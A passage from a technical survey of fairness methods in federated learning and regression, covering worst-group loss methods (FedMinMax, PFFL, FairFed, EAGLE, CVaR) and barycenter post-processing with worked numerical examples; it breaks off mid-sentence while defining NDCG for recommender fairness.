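An older method, agnostic federated learning (AFL), minimises the worst client's loss instead. Papadaki and colleagues show when this is equivalent to minimising the worst group's loss, assuming that each group's data has the same distribution at every client. Under that assumption, AFL minimises the worst loss over only those group weightings that a mixture of clients can produce. If one client has 80% women and another has 20%, the weight on women can range only from 0.2 to 0.8. If every client has the same mix, the weight is fixed. If each group has a client to itself, every weighting is possible and the two methods agree.

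Their simulation with 40 clients and two groups follows this pattern. The outcome is yes or no, and the table gives each group's Brier score, which is the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome, summed over both possible outcomes.

| | Every client has both groups: worse-off group | Better-off group | Every client has one group: worse-off group | Better-off group |
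|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.487 | 0.214 | 0.483 | 0.219 |
| AFL | 0.485 | 0.216 | 0.451 | 0.310 |
| FedMinMax | 0.451 | 0.310 | 0.451 | 0.309 |

On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing photographs in which each type of garment counted as a group, FedMinMax lowered the loss for shirts, the type with the highest loss, from 0.492 to 0.307 when every client had all types. The loss for T-shirts rose from 0.243 to 0.261. Using one weight per group across the federation also helped. On CIFAR-10 with 40 clients, the worst group's loss was 0.351 for FedMinMax and 0.381 for a variant that weighted each group separately at each client.

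The tests on these three datasets used the Brier score, so FedMinMax has worked with a squared loss, though only on predicted probabilities. The tests on Adult and census employment data used cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The 2022 paper notes that the approach also applies to regression but includes no regression test.

### Capping each group's loss

*Fair Federated Learning via Bounded Group Loss* (Hu, Wu and Smith, 2022) minimises the average loss while capping each group's loss, $L_a\le\zeta$. Hu, Wu and Smith prefer this cap to equal losses partly because it is easier to optimise. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the parameters, as squared error is for a linear model, the problem stays convex with the cap, but generally not with a limit on the difference between two groups' losses.

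Their algorithm, PFFL, gives each group a penalty weight $\lambda_a$:

1. The server keeps a running score $\theta_a$ for each group, starting at 0, and sets $\lambda_a=B\,e^{\theta_a}/(1+\sum_{a'}e^{\theta_{a'}})$, where $B$ limits the total penalty.
2. The clients run several rounds of FedAvg on the ordinary loss plus $\sum_a\lambda_a(L_a-\zeta)$.
3. Each client reports its part of every group's excess over the cap. The server adds the total excess, times a step size, to $\theta_a$.
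4. After repeating steps 1 to 3, the server averages all the models. It returns the average if no group exceeds the cap by more than a set tolerance, and otherwise returns nothing.

If every group is below the cap, the scores fall and the 1 in the denominator lets the penalties approach zero, so training becomes ordinary FedAvg. FedMinMax's weights cannot all approach zero because they always sum to 1. Hu and colleagues show that FedMinMax is the special case of their method with a cap of zero and no separate term for average loss.

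If some model meets the cap, the excess on the training data is at most $(M+2\nu)/B$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\nu$ measures how far the optimisation is from finished. This guarantee is reasonable when losses are small. For wages up to 200,000 dollars, expressed in thousands, the largest squared error is 40,000. With $B=500$, the highest value in their experiments, a group could exceed its cap by 80. A group with a cap of 100, equivalent to a typical error of 10,000 dollars, could then have a loss of 180, equivalent to 13,400 dollars. The real excess should usually be far smaller, because the proof needs only the difference in average loss between the returned model and the best model that meets the cap, which is at most $M$.

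For people outside the training data, the paper adds a sampling error that shrinks as $\sqrt K/m_a$, where $m_a$ is the group's size. That rate looks too optimistic, because even for one fixed model, the average loss over $m_a$ people typically differs from the true average by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{m_a}$.

All the experiments use binary classification, on employment data from 50 American states, photographs of celebrities split among 472 clients, and COMPAS split among 10. On each dataset, PFFL reached both a lower maximum group loss and a higher accuracy than FedAvg, and a global cap gave a better trade-off than separate caps inside each client. The paper reports these results as curves. Its second criterion, a cap for each group and each true label, would have the binning problem with a continuous outcome.

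### FairFed: reweighting clients

FairFed changes the weights of clients and leaves the choice of local fairness method to them. Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, objected that other methods make clients reveal the model's performance on each of their groups. In FairFed, each client $k$ measures the fairness gap $F_k$ of the current model on its own data, and secure aggregation gives the server the global gap $F$. The client's mismatch is $\Delta_k=|F-F_k|$, and its weight in the average changes by

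$$\omega_k\leftarrow\omega_k-\beta\Bigl(\Delta_k-\frac1K\sum_i\Delta_i\Bigr),$$

after which the server rescales the weights to sum to 1. Clients whose gap resembles the global one gain influence. With $\beta=0$, the method is FedAvg.

On the Adult dataset, when clients' data differed greatly, the gap in true positive rates between women and men was 17.4 points under FedAvg and 5.2 points with the best purely local method. FairFed with locally reweighted data reduced the gap to 1.7 points, while accuracy fell from 83.5% to 83.0%. When clients' data was nearly identical, FairFed and local correction performed about the same, with gaps of 1.3 and 1.4 points. With 51 census regions as clients, the gap fell only from 6.2 to 5.0 points.

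Ezzeldin and colleagues leave regression to future work, but their update needs only a single number that each client can compute locally and the server can compute from sums over clients. The difference between two groups' mean squared errors, $L_a-L_b$, meets this requirement because it is a sum of one term per client. The difference between their average residuals, which *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) uses as a penalty on pooled data, also meets it. The outcome has to be standardised first, because the weights are fractions and a mismatch of several million squared dollars would be far larger than they are.

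FairFed's comparison of local and global gaps can also fail. In the earlier example of two clients with swapped groups, the local gaps are $+1$ and $-1$ and the global gap is 0. Both clients have a mismatch of 1, so their weights never change and FairFed has no effect beyond the local corrections.

A client with only one group has no gap between groups to report, so FairFed uses the difference between the client's accuracy and the overall accuracy instead. This lowers the weight of a client whose group is hardest to predict. Suppose three equally large clients have mean squared errors of 1, 1 and 4, and only the client with 4 has patients from a certain group. With $\beta=0.1$ and error in place of accuracy, that client's weight falls from 0.33 to 0.27 in one round and would reach zero after five if the errors stayed the same. FedMinMax would instead move all the weight to that client. If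 its high error comes from careless record-keeping, the federation then trains on the worst data. When only one client holds a group, neither method distinguishes a group that is hard to predict from a client with bad records.

### When one group is harder to predict

If the length of hospital stays, given the recorded features, has a variance of 4 for men and 1 for women, the lowest possible mean squared errors are 4 and 1. A model can therefore reach strict error parity only by predicting less accurately for women than it could.

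Minimising the worst group's loss avoids this only if the model can predict well for both groups at once, because then making women's predictions worse doesn't help men. Suppose 800 men and 200 women have identical records, so a model without access to gender must give them all the same prediction. The men stay 6 days on average and the women 8, with the variances above. In the table, "excess" is a group's error above its lowest possible value.

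| Rule | Prediction | Men's error | Women's error | Men's excess | Women's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 6.4 days | 4.16 | 3.56 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| Lowest worst-group error | 6.25 days | 4.06 | 4.06 | 0.06 | 3.06 |
| Equal excess | 7 days | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary training already favours the men because the women are the minority. Minimising the worst group's error favours the men even more, because noise in their stays gives them the higher error. FedMinMax would do this by cutting the women's weight from 0.2 to 0.125. Capping both groups' error at 5 changes nothing, since ordinary training already meets that cap, and no model can meet a cap below 4.06.

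The same thing happens in the simulation that favoured FedMinMax. Depending on a single feature, the probability of a positive outcome was 0.3 or 0.6 in one group and 0.1 or 0.9 in the other. The best possible Brier scores are therefore 0.45 and 0.18. Under FedAvg, the groups' scores were 0.037 and 0.034 above these values, so the groups were treated nearly equally. FedMinMax reduced the noisier group's score to its minimum but left the other group's score 0.13 above its minimum.

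In regression, squared error grows with the size of the outcome, a difficulty that classification losses mostly hide. If wages are measured in thousands of dollars, a model that misses every wage by 10% has a mean squared error of 100 for people who earn 100,000 dollars and 9 for people who earn 30,000, so FedMinMax would concentrate on the high earners. Predicting the logarithm of the wage makes the two errors equal. All clients must use the same transformation, because if each hospital or firm standardised outcomes with its own mean and standard deviation, the sum of a group's errors across clients would mix different units.

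A few extreme outcomes can also determine which group has the largest error. In a group of 100 patients with a mean squared error of 4, one patient who stays 100 days longer than predicted raises the mean squared error to 104, but raises the mean absolute error only from about 1.6 to 2.6 days. The absolute loss is more stable, but it gives less weight to the long stays that may matter most to the patients.

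*FairMT* (2025), a method for models that perform several tasks, equalises average absolute or squared errors between groups. The paper argues that this also brings the groups' distributions of predictions closer, but that does not hold in general. The perfect wage model discussed earlier satisfies error parity but not demographic parity.

### Measuring loss against the best achievable

Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, make this objection about clients. Under exact loss parity, every client's loss must be at least as high as the best loss that the worst-placed client could achieve. They propose to equalise the loss gap $r_k=L_k-L_k^*$, where $L_k^*$ is the lowest loss the client could reach by training on its own data. Their algorithm, EAGLE, adds $\lambda$ times the variance of these gaps to the FedAvg objective. In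 each round, a client's gradient gets the weight

$$1+\frac{4\lambda}{K-1}\sum_{k'\ne k}(r_k-r_{k'}),$$

which the server computes from the gaps that clients report and keeps fixed during the local steps. The weight of a client far ahead of the others can be negative, and training then raises that client's loss on purpose.

With ten clients holding very different handwritten characters, a linear model gave these results:

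| | Largest loss gap | Variance of gaps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.106 | 0.033 | 69.2% |
| AFL | 0.152 | 0.037 | 68.7% |
| EAGLE, $\lambda=1$ | 0.073 | 0.020 | 68.7% |
| EAGLE, $\lambda=5$ | 0.203 | 0.020 | 65.0% |

The standard deviation of the largest gap across runs was above 0.12 for every method, so the evidence that EAGLE helps the worst-placed client is weak. The reduction in variance is clearer. A large $\lambda$ brings back the original problem. On a set of partly ambiguous digits, FedAvg gave every client a lower loss than its own local model. With $\lambda=3$, the gaps were almost equal, but every client did worse than with its local model.

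All of this concerns clients and classification, and extending it to groups and regression needs additional steps. A client can estimate $L_k^*$ by training on its own data, but a group's records are spread over many clients. Estimating $L_a^*$ would therefore take a separate federated training run for each group, with sensitive attributes available to select the records. The server could then use these estimates to set the caps in PFFL, whose general form allows a different cap for each constraint. In the hospital example, allowing each group an excess of 1 gives caps of 5 for men and 2 for women, and only a prediction of 7 days meets both.

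Small groups are the main obstacle. If 40 women are too few to train a good model, their best error might be estimated at 3 instead of 1. With ordinary training, which gives them an error of 3.56, their excess error would then appear to be 0.56 instead of 2.56, and the correction would stop far too early. A developer could instead set the best error to the lower of the group's own estimate and the lowest error that any jointly trained model reached for the group.

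A deeper objection to using excess loss is that the best achievable loss depends on what the clients recorded. If hospitals keep poorer notes on women, women's stays are harder to predict, and excess loss leaves out this disadvantage, while plain group loss includes it. Reporting both shows how much of a group's loss a better model could remove and how much would require better data.

### Worst-case fairness without group labels

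Every method so far needs to know who belongs to which group. Hospitals may not record race or religion, and privacy law may restrict collecting them. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups*, protect any group that makes up at least a share $\rho$ of the population, whoever its members are. Their method minimises the average loss of the worst-served fraction $\rho$, a quantity known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR):

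$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\min_c\;c+\frac1\rho\,E\bigl[\max(0,\,L-c)\bigr].$$

Here $L$ is one person's loss, and the best threshold $c$ separates the worst-served fraction $\rho$ of people from everyone else. Any group that makes up at least a share $\rho$ of the people has an average loss no higher than the average loss of that worst-served fraction.

Once the server has chosen $c$, the expectation is a sum over people, so each client can compute its own part. Suppose five patients at hospital 1 have squared errors of 0, 1, 1, 4 and 4, and five at hospital 2 have 0, 1, 9, 16 and 25. With $\rho=0.2$ and $c=10$, the errors' excesses over $c$ add up to 0 at hospital 1 and 21 at hospital 2, and the formula gives $10+21/(0.2\times10)=20.5$. This is the average of the two worst errors, 16 and 25. Taking the worst fifth at each hospital separately would give the average of 4 and 25, which is 14.5 and too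 low.

The algorithm, FedSRCVaR, trains $c$ along with the model. Clients update both on their own records, and the server averages the results. FedSRCVaR smooths the kink at $L=c$ and mixes in the average loss with a weight $\epsilon$, so that people with losses below the threshold $c$ still influence training. The convergence proof assumes a convex loss between 0 and 1, so squared errors would need clipping and rescaling.

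Papadaki and colleagues tested it on four classification tasks, including predicting deaths in intensive care at 11 hospitals. With $\epsilon$ near 0, its loss for the worst-served fraction was about as low as for methods with access to pooled data, and in many settings lower than for FedAvg and AFL. Taking 5 or 10 local steps per round instead of one increased that loss when $\rho$ was small.

A small $\rho$ also makes the model less useful. As $\rho$ shrinks, a classifier eventually assigns the same probability to every class, because that limits the worst loss. Similarly, a model trained with squared error eventually predicts the midpoint between the smallest and largest plausible outcomes. If patients with the same records stay between 2 and 60 days, and 6 on average, the model would predict 31 days for all of them.

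Unequal noise is a greater problem here than with known groups, because the method selects people by their loss. In regression, many of the people with the highest loss had unusual outcomes that no model could have predicted. Giving them extra weight can pull everyone else's predictions away from their average outcomes without helping any group that a law or a hospital would recognise.

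## Correcting predictions after training

A developer can also train the model for accuracy alone and then change its predictions, which is called post-processing. Post-processing avoids retraining with many penalty weights, and it works on a model that someone else trained. For numeric predictions, there is a formula for the best possible correction that achieves demographic parity.

### Same rank, same prediction

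Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, derived the predictor with the lowest mean squared error among all those that satisfy full demographic parity. It takes a person's rank within their own group, looks up the prediction at that rank in every group, and returns the average of those predictions, weighted by group size:

$$g(x,a)=\sum_b r_b\,Q_b\bigl(G_a(f(x,a))\bigr).$$

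Here $f(x,a)$ is the original prediction for a person with features $x$ in group $a$. $G_a$ turns it into a rank, $Q_b$ gives group $b$'s prediction at that rank, and $r_b$ is group $b$'s share of the population.

Suppose two groups are equally large and a model predicts salaries in thousands of dollars. Its predictions are uniform between 20 and 40 for group $A$ and between 30 and 70 for group $B$. Someone in group $A$ with a prediction of 35 is at rank 0.75. The person at that rank in group $B$ has a prediction of 60, so both get the average, 47.5. At any rank $u$ the two predictions are $20+20u$ and $30+40u$, which average $25+30u$, so both groups' corrected predictions are uniform between 25 and 55.

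The correction never changes the order of people within a group, so it can't fix the ranking if the model ranks one group's members badly.

### Why parity costs what it does

The formula already given for the cost of full parity follows in three steps, assuming that $f$ is the best possible prediction:

1. The outcome differs from $f$ only by noise that averages zero for any features. Replacing $f$ with $g$ therefore adds exactly $E[(g-f)^2]$ to the mean squared error.
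2. Parity forces $g$ to have one distribution $\nu$ in every group. Moving group $a$'s predictions to $\nu$ costs at least $W_2(a,\nu)^2$ per person, because $W_2$ measures the cheapest way to pair the values of two distributions. For numbers, the cheapest way is to match equal ranks.
3. At each rank, the value with the smallest weighted squared distance to the groups' predictions is their weighted average. The best $\nu$ is therefore the barycenter.

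The added error is $\sum_a r_a W_2(a,\text{barycenter})^2$, the weighted spread of the groups' predictions. In the example, the groups differ by $10+20u$ at rank $u$ and each moves half of that, so the added error is

$$\tfrac14\int_0^1(10+20u)^2\,du\approx108 .$$

The typical prediction changes by about 10,400 dollars. Most of the mean squared change, 108, comes from the gap between the groups' averages, 30 and 50. A developer who wanted only mean parity could add 10 to every prediction in group $A$ and subtract 10 from every prediction in group $B$, for a mean squared change of 100. Making the spreads equal as well adds the other 8.

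The correction doesn't change the total salary bill, because the barycenter has the same average as the original predictions. Chzhen and colleagues note that an employer who hires one person from each group, both at the same rank within their group, pays more than before if the larger group had the higher salaries. Across the whole population, the raises and cuts cancel out, because the smaller group's raises are larger than the other group's cuts but go to fewer people.

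For partial parity, the developer mixes the two predictions, using $(1-t)f+tg$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. For two groups, this is the proportional shrinking that Wang and colleagues found best under a $W_2$ tolerance, and it adds $t^2$ times as much error as full parity does. With $t=\tfrac12$, group $A$'s predictions range from 22.5 to 47.5 and group $B$'s from 27.5 to 62.5, and the added error is 27. Changing $t$ requires no retraining.

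### Estimating the map

Like the relaxed corrections, the rank map needs no true outcomes. Chzhen and colleagues split each group's predictions into two halves, estimate ranks from one half and quantiles from the other, and add a tiny random number to each prediction so that no two are equal. For any original model and any population, the largest gap between two groups' cumulative distributions of corrected predictions then averages at most $6/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of people in the smaller group's sample.

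Tie-breaking can matter a great deal. In the earlier example, where an employer's model gives every older candidate the same prediction, the random numbers alone decide the older candidates' ranks, which the rank map then turns into different salaries.

The tests used numeric targets and pooled data. The table gives results for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, and the errors are mean squared errors.

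| | Ordinary model: error | Gap | Training method of Agarwal, Dudík and Wu: error | Gap | Rank map: error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates | 0.020 | 0.45 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.033 | 0.08 |
| Law students' grades | 0.046 | 0.11 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.064 | 0.02 |
| Grades in a national youth survey | 0.055 | 0.55 | 0.065 | 0.07 | 0.070 | 0.03 |
| Portuguese pupils' final grades | 3.59 | 0.45 | 3.87 | 0.07 | 4.18 | 0.02 |

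The rank map left the smallest gap on every task and had the highest error. On the crime data, the parity requirement accounts for nearly all of the increase in error. The two groups of communities are almost equally large, with average crime rates of 0.35 and 0.13. If a model's predictions reproduce those averages, parity must add at least $\tfrac14\times0.22^2=0.012$ to the error, and the actual increase was 0.013. The trade-off is worse for the law students' grades, since the gap was small to begin with and the error still rose by 39%.

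### Does training for fairness do better?

Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, shows that when data is plentiful, a model trained with fairness in mind cannot beat a corrected ordinary one by much. He compares the best worst-case error that any learning method can guarantee, with and without parity. Regression with parity is at least as hard as ordinary regression, and its error is at most a constant multiple of the ordinary error plus the error of estimating the map. The map is a function of a single number, so it is usually easier to learn than the regression, and the errors with and without parity then shrink at the same rate. A developer can therefore put the effort into the best ordinary regression and correct its predictions afterwards.

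The theorem requires that the map never stretch or compress distances by more than a fixed factor. The salary example meets this condition because the map stretches group $A$'s range by a factor of 1.5 and compresses group $B$'s to three quarters of its length, but a model that gives many people the same prediction does not. The theorem also assumes that the ordinary regression is as good as possible, which federated averaging may not produce when clients differ. Differences between clients can therefore make the corrected predictions less accurate, but they don't weaken Chzhen and colleagues' fairness guarantee, which holds for any original model.

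The weighted average is the best fair prediction only for squared error and a few other losses, such as the usual Poisson loss for expected claim counts. Feng and colleagues show that for many other losses, the best fair prediction is still a single increasing function of a person's rank within their group. For absolute error, this function generally has no closed form. But any function of the rank satisfies parity, so developers can fit it by ordinary loss minimisation with no fairness term. In a federation, clients who know the ranks could do this with plain federated averaging.

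### Building the map across clients

The correction depends on each group's distribution of predictions over all clients. Suppose the clients have already trained a model with federated averaging. They could then proceed as follows:

1. Each client counts its people by group and prediction on a shared grid of cells, and the server adds up the counts, as in an audit with secure aggregation.
2. The totals give the server each group's quantile function and its share of the population. It averages the quantile functions by share and sends the clients one lookup table per group.
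3. Each client corrects its own predictions with the tables.

Clients could send quantiles instead, provided that the server rebuilds each group's distribution from them and doesn't average them.

Take two equally large groups of 100 people. Client 1 holds 80% of group $A$, with predictions uniform between 20 and 30, and 20% of group $B$, between 30 and 50. Client 2 holds the other 20% of group $A$, between 30 and 40, and 80% of group $B$, between 50 and 70. The counts are:

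| Predictions | 20–30 | 30–40 | 40–50 | 50–60 | 60–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group $A$, client 1 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group $A$, client 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group $A$, total | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group $B$, client 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Group $B$, client 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Group $B$, total | 0 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

Someone from group $A$ at client 1 with a prediction of 25 is at rank 0.4 in all of group $A$. Group $B$'s prediction at that rank is 55, so the corrected prediction is 40. Real predictions are not spread evenly within cells, so the cells should be narrow. With 100 cells and two groups, each client sends 200 whole numbers once.

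Nobody appears to have published a test of such a correction for federated regression, but federated post-processing exists for classification. *Post-Fair Federated Learning* (2024), which claims to be the first work of this kind, corrects binary and multi-class decisions for fairness between groups and between the clients' communities. *LoGoFair* corrects for local and global group fairness.

The closest work on regression is *Federated Calculation of the Free-Support Transportation Barycenter by Single-Loop Dual Decomposition* (Lin and Ruszczyński, 2025). They give fair insurance premiums as a motivation and compute a barycenter without collecting the underlying data. The server and the devices share a list of candidate points. In each iteration, every device sends a score for how useful each point would be for its own data, and the server keeps the points with the highest totals. They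 tested the method only on artificial two-dimensional distributions, where it took 2,204 iterations and 24 seconds to match the quality of a standard method.

Single-number predictions don't need this method, because sorting solves the problem in one round. The method might be useful for a model that predicts several numbers at once, such as a patient's length of stay and cost, because such predictions have no single ranking. It treats each device's data as one distribution to be averaged, so if each hospital held several groups, the result would be a barycenter of hospitals rather than of groups.

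### What happens when each client corrects its own predictions

Each client could instead build a rank map from its own people, with no further communication. In the example with 80% and 20%, client 1 weights the groups by their local shares and gives everyone predictions uniform between 22 and 34. Client 2 gives everyone predictions between 46 and 64. This removes the gap within each client. The table compares average predictions under this and other corrections.

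| | Client 1: $A$ | Client 1: $B$ | Client 2: $A$ | Client 2: $B$ | All of $A$ | All of $B$ | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 40 | 35 | 60 | 27 | 56 | 0 |
| Separate local maps | 28 | 28 | 55 | 55 | 33.4 | 49.6 | 69 |
| One global map | 39.1 | 30.6 | 51.3 | 44.2 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 219 |
| One distribution for everybody | 41.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 252 |

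Local maps reduce the global gap in averages only from 29 to 16.2. The remaining gap is due entirely to how the groups are distributed across clients. The clients' averages differ by 27, and the share of group $B$ that is at client 2 is 60 percentage points higher than the share of group $A$ that is there, which gives $0.6\times27=16.2$. Local maps also add more error than necessary for this reduction. Applying 44% of the global correction to the original predictions leaves the same gap of 16.2 and adds an error of only 43.

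However, the global map reverses the gaps between groups within clients. At client 1, group $B$'s average prediction was 15 higher than group $A$'s and is now 8.4 lower. A person from group $B$ with a prediction of 40 is near the bottom of group $B$ as a whole and so gets a low corrected prediction, even though everyone from group $A$ at that client had a prediction below 40. An employer that adopted the global map would see a new disparity in its own workforce.

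Local and global parity can both hold here only if the two clients have the same distribution of predictions. The distribution that loses the least accuracy is uniform between 34 and 49, and its loss is 15% larger than under global parity alone. Like the common target of Han and colleagues, it also removes differences between clients that have nothing to do with the groups. For classification, *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* uses a linear program that limits the local and global gaps together, so a designer can set a tolerance for each. A similar program over prediction cells should work for regression.

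Zhou and Goel (2025) argue for local correction in *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework*. Clients train a shared model with federated averaging, and each then corrects its own copy. A client can choose its own fairness criterion and sensitive attribute or skip the correction, and it shares no information about groups. Zhou and Goel tested two corrections for equalized odds on yes-or-no tasks. One flips some decisions at random, with probabilities that depend on the person's group and the original decision. The other retrains the network's last layer with a fairness term.

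On COMPAS with four clients, both corrections lowered the average gap inside clients at all five levels of difference between the clients. Their results also varied less between runs than those of FairFed, which adjusts clients' weights. Flipping decisions worked best when the clients were fairly similar, and retraining the last layer worked best when they differed most. Zhou and Goel judge fairness by gaps inside clients, so their results can't show whether a gap like the 16.2 above remains in the whole population.

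Local correction also needs enough people from each group at each client. Zhou and Goel dropped their most uneven split of COMPAS because one client had no African-American defendants who had not reoffended, which made it impossible to measure equalized odds there. Numeric predictions require more data because a client must estimate whole distributions instead of a few rates. With 40 people from the smaller group, Chzhen and colleagues' guarantee allows an average gap of 0.94, so it guarantees almost nothing. If 100 similar clients pool their counts, the limit falls to 0.095. A shared map therefore helps even when the clients' distributions are identical and local and global parity are the same.

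### Adding noise to the counts

*Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a private version of the barycenter correction for pooled data. The method counts predictions by group and cell, adds noise to every count, and adjusts the noisy cumulative distributions so that they never decrease and stay between 0 and 1. A linear program then finds the barycenter and the probabilities of moving a prediction from one cell to another. These later steps use only the noisy counts, so the whole correction is as private as the counts are.

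The number of cells $k$ matters more than it does without noise. For $n$ people, the added error grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac kn}+\frac{k}{n\epsilon}+\frac1k .$$

The last term comes from rounding predictions to the middle of a cell, and the others come from sampling and noise. Rounding doesn't affect parity, so using fewer cells always improves the fairness guarantee. With a single cell, everyone gets the same prediction, which satisfies parity exactly but is useless for telling people apart.

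Xian and colleagues tested this on crime rates in 1,994 communities and on the grades of 21,983 law students in four racial groups, the smallest with 628 people in the training data. Privacy made little difference until $\epsilon$ fell to 0.1, or to 0.5 with 180 cells. This is because the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 28 at $\epsilon=0.1$ but only 2.8 at $\epsilon=1$, while the smallest group has an average of 17 people in each of 36 cells. Under heavy noise, allowing a small gap sometimes gave a better result than requiring exact parity, which fitted the noise. They applied the correction to the true outcomes, as if a perfect model had predicted them, so the tests measure only the error that the correction adds.

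This method should be easy to move to a federation, because it uses only counts that secure aggregation can add up. Adding the noise once, to the total, gives the same accuracy as with pooled data. But if each of 50 clients adds the full amount to protect its own message, the noise in the total is about seven times as large.

### When the model may not know a person's group

Like the relaxed corrections, the rank map uses each person's group at prediction time, which the law may forbid. An original salary of 35 becomes 47.5 in group $A$ and about 29 in group $B$. Chzhen and colleagues assume that the attribute is available and leave the case where it is unavailable to future work.

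*Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) presents a method that needs no sensitive attribute at prediction time. It finds the correction by minimising a smooth convex function, using a stream of data about people whose outcomes are unknown. It can handle several sensitive attributes and relaxed versions of parity. Xian and colleagues sketch a similar private method, in which a second model uses a person's other features to estimate the probability that they belong to each group. The correction then uses those probabilities in place of the group. They note that this takes more data and that fairness depends on how accurate the second model is.

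Correcting predictions without using group membership can make them much less accurate. Suppose salaries depend only on the type of job, and half the people have jobs worth 30 while half have jobs worth 50. Two groups are equally large, with 80% of group $A$ in the lower-paid jobs and 80% of group $B$ in the higher-paid ones. A correction that uses group membership changes the prediction to 40 for 60% of people and leaves the rest unchanged, for an added error of 60. Without group membership, the correction can only depend on job type, and the groups' distributions match only if both types of job get the same predictions. The best choice is then to predict 40 for everybody, which gives an added error of 100 and removes all information about the job from the predictions.

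A federation could probably train such a correction, since clients can train on their own data and share only model updates, but this too seems untested. For global parity, the second model should estimate group membership in the combined population, which is what federated averaging is designed to do. Parity within each client would need separate estimates, because the same features can indicate different groups at different clients. Some clients must still record the sensitive attribute for training, and the federation ends up with a model that guesses people's race or gender, which the privacy rules may have been meant to prevent.

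## Measuring fairness in recommendation

A recommender system also predicts numbers, such as the rating a user would give a film, but users rarely see these predictions. For each user, the system sorts the items by predicted score and shows the top few, usually between one and twenty. Fair predictions don't guarantee fair lists, so each needs its own measures.

Many recommenders predict ratings by matrix factorisation. The system learns a short list of numbers $p_i$ for each user $i$ and $q_j$ for each item $j$, and predicts the rating

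$$y_{ij}=p_i\cdot q_j+u_i+v_j ,$$

where $u_i$ allows for generous raters and $v_j$ for popular items. Vassøy and Langseth (2023), in *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, distinguish rating-based systems, which usually learn by regression, from ranking-based systems, which learn to put preferred items near the top.

A recommender affects both its users, who want useful lists, and the musicians, sellers or writers behind the items, who want to appear in them. User-side fairness usually means that groups of users get equally good recommendations. Item-side fairness means that groups of items or their providers get a fair share of users' attention. In hiring, the recruiter is often the user and the applicants are the items.

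### Errors in predicted ratings

Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, proposed four measures of user-side fairness for ratings. Their running example is a system that recommends courses to students. Let $e_{a,j}$ be the average error (predicted minus true rating) for course $j$ among the women who rated it, and $e_{b,j}$ the same for men. Each measure averages a gap over the $n$ courses:

$$\begin{aligned}
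\text{value unfairness}&=\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_j|e_{a,j}-e_{b,j}|\\
\text{absolute unfairness}&=\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_j\bigl||e_{a,j}|-|e_{b,j}|\bigr|\\
\text{underestimation unfairness}&=\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_j|\max(0,-e_{a,j})-\max(0,-e_{b,j})|\\
\text{overestimation unfairness}&=\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_j|\max(0,e_{a,j})-\max(0,e_{b,j})|
\end{aligned}$$

Here are the values for a single course:

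| Women's average error | Men's average error | Value | Absolute | Under | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| +1.5 | +0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the system steers women away from the course and men towards it. Absolute unfairness is still zero because the predictions for both groups are equally far off. Error parity has the same weakness in regression. Underestimation matters most when missing a recommendation harms the user, as when a strong student never hears about a subject, and overestimation matters most when bad recommendations waste users' time.

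For every course, the underestimation and overestimation gaps add up to the value gap, and the absolute gap is never larger than the value gap. This contradicts an example from Yao and Huang, in which women's predictions are off by 2 points in either direction and men's are within 1 point. They expect high absolute unfairness but possibly low value unfairness. The absolute unfairness formula can't produce that result because it averages errors within a group before taking the absolute value, so errors of $+2$ and $-2$ for the same course cancel. Detecting this kind of unfairness requires taking the absolute value of each person's error before averaging, as in error parity.

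Averaging over items also gives a course with ten ratings as much weight as a course with a thousand. Most items in a real catalogue have few ratings, so chance alone produces some unfairness on all four measures.

### When parity is the wrong aim

Mean parity for ratings holds when the groups' average predicted ratings are equal. In the film ratings that Yao and Huang took from MovieLens, a public dataset, women gave musicals 3.79 points on average and men gave them 3.58. A model that predicted every rating perfectly would therefore violate parity for musicals.

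Yao and Huang also simulated 400 students and 300 courses, in which few women were interested in science and technology and women gave those courses few ratings. Penalising the parity gap during training reduced it from 0.362 to 0.251 but raised value unfairness from 0.649 to 0.697. Penalising value unfairness instead reduced it to 0.245 and lowered the squared prediction error from 0.317 to 0.130. On real film ratings, the value penalty lowered value unfairness only from 0.234 to 0.223, and the parity penalty left it almost unchanged.

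Whether a system should follow differences in taste between groups depends on what it recommends. *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems* (2018) notes that people expect clothing recommendations to differ by gender, but that job recommendations should not. The paper compares a group's preference for a category in the input data with the preference reflected in the group's recommendations. If women made 60% of their past choices from one category and the system fills 90% of their lists with it, the recommendations exaggerate their preference.

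### The quality of a list

For lists, the most common user-side measure is the gap between two groups' average NDCG or recall. Recall is the share of a user's relevant items that appear in the list. NDCG also depends on their position. If $v_r$ is the relevance of the item in place $r$ of a list of length $k$, then

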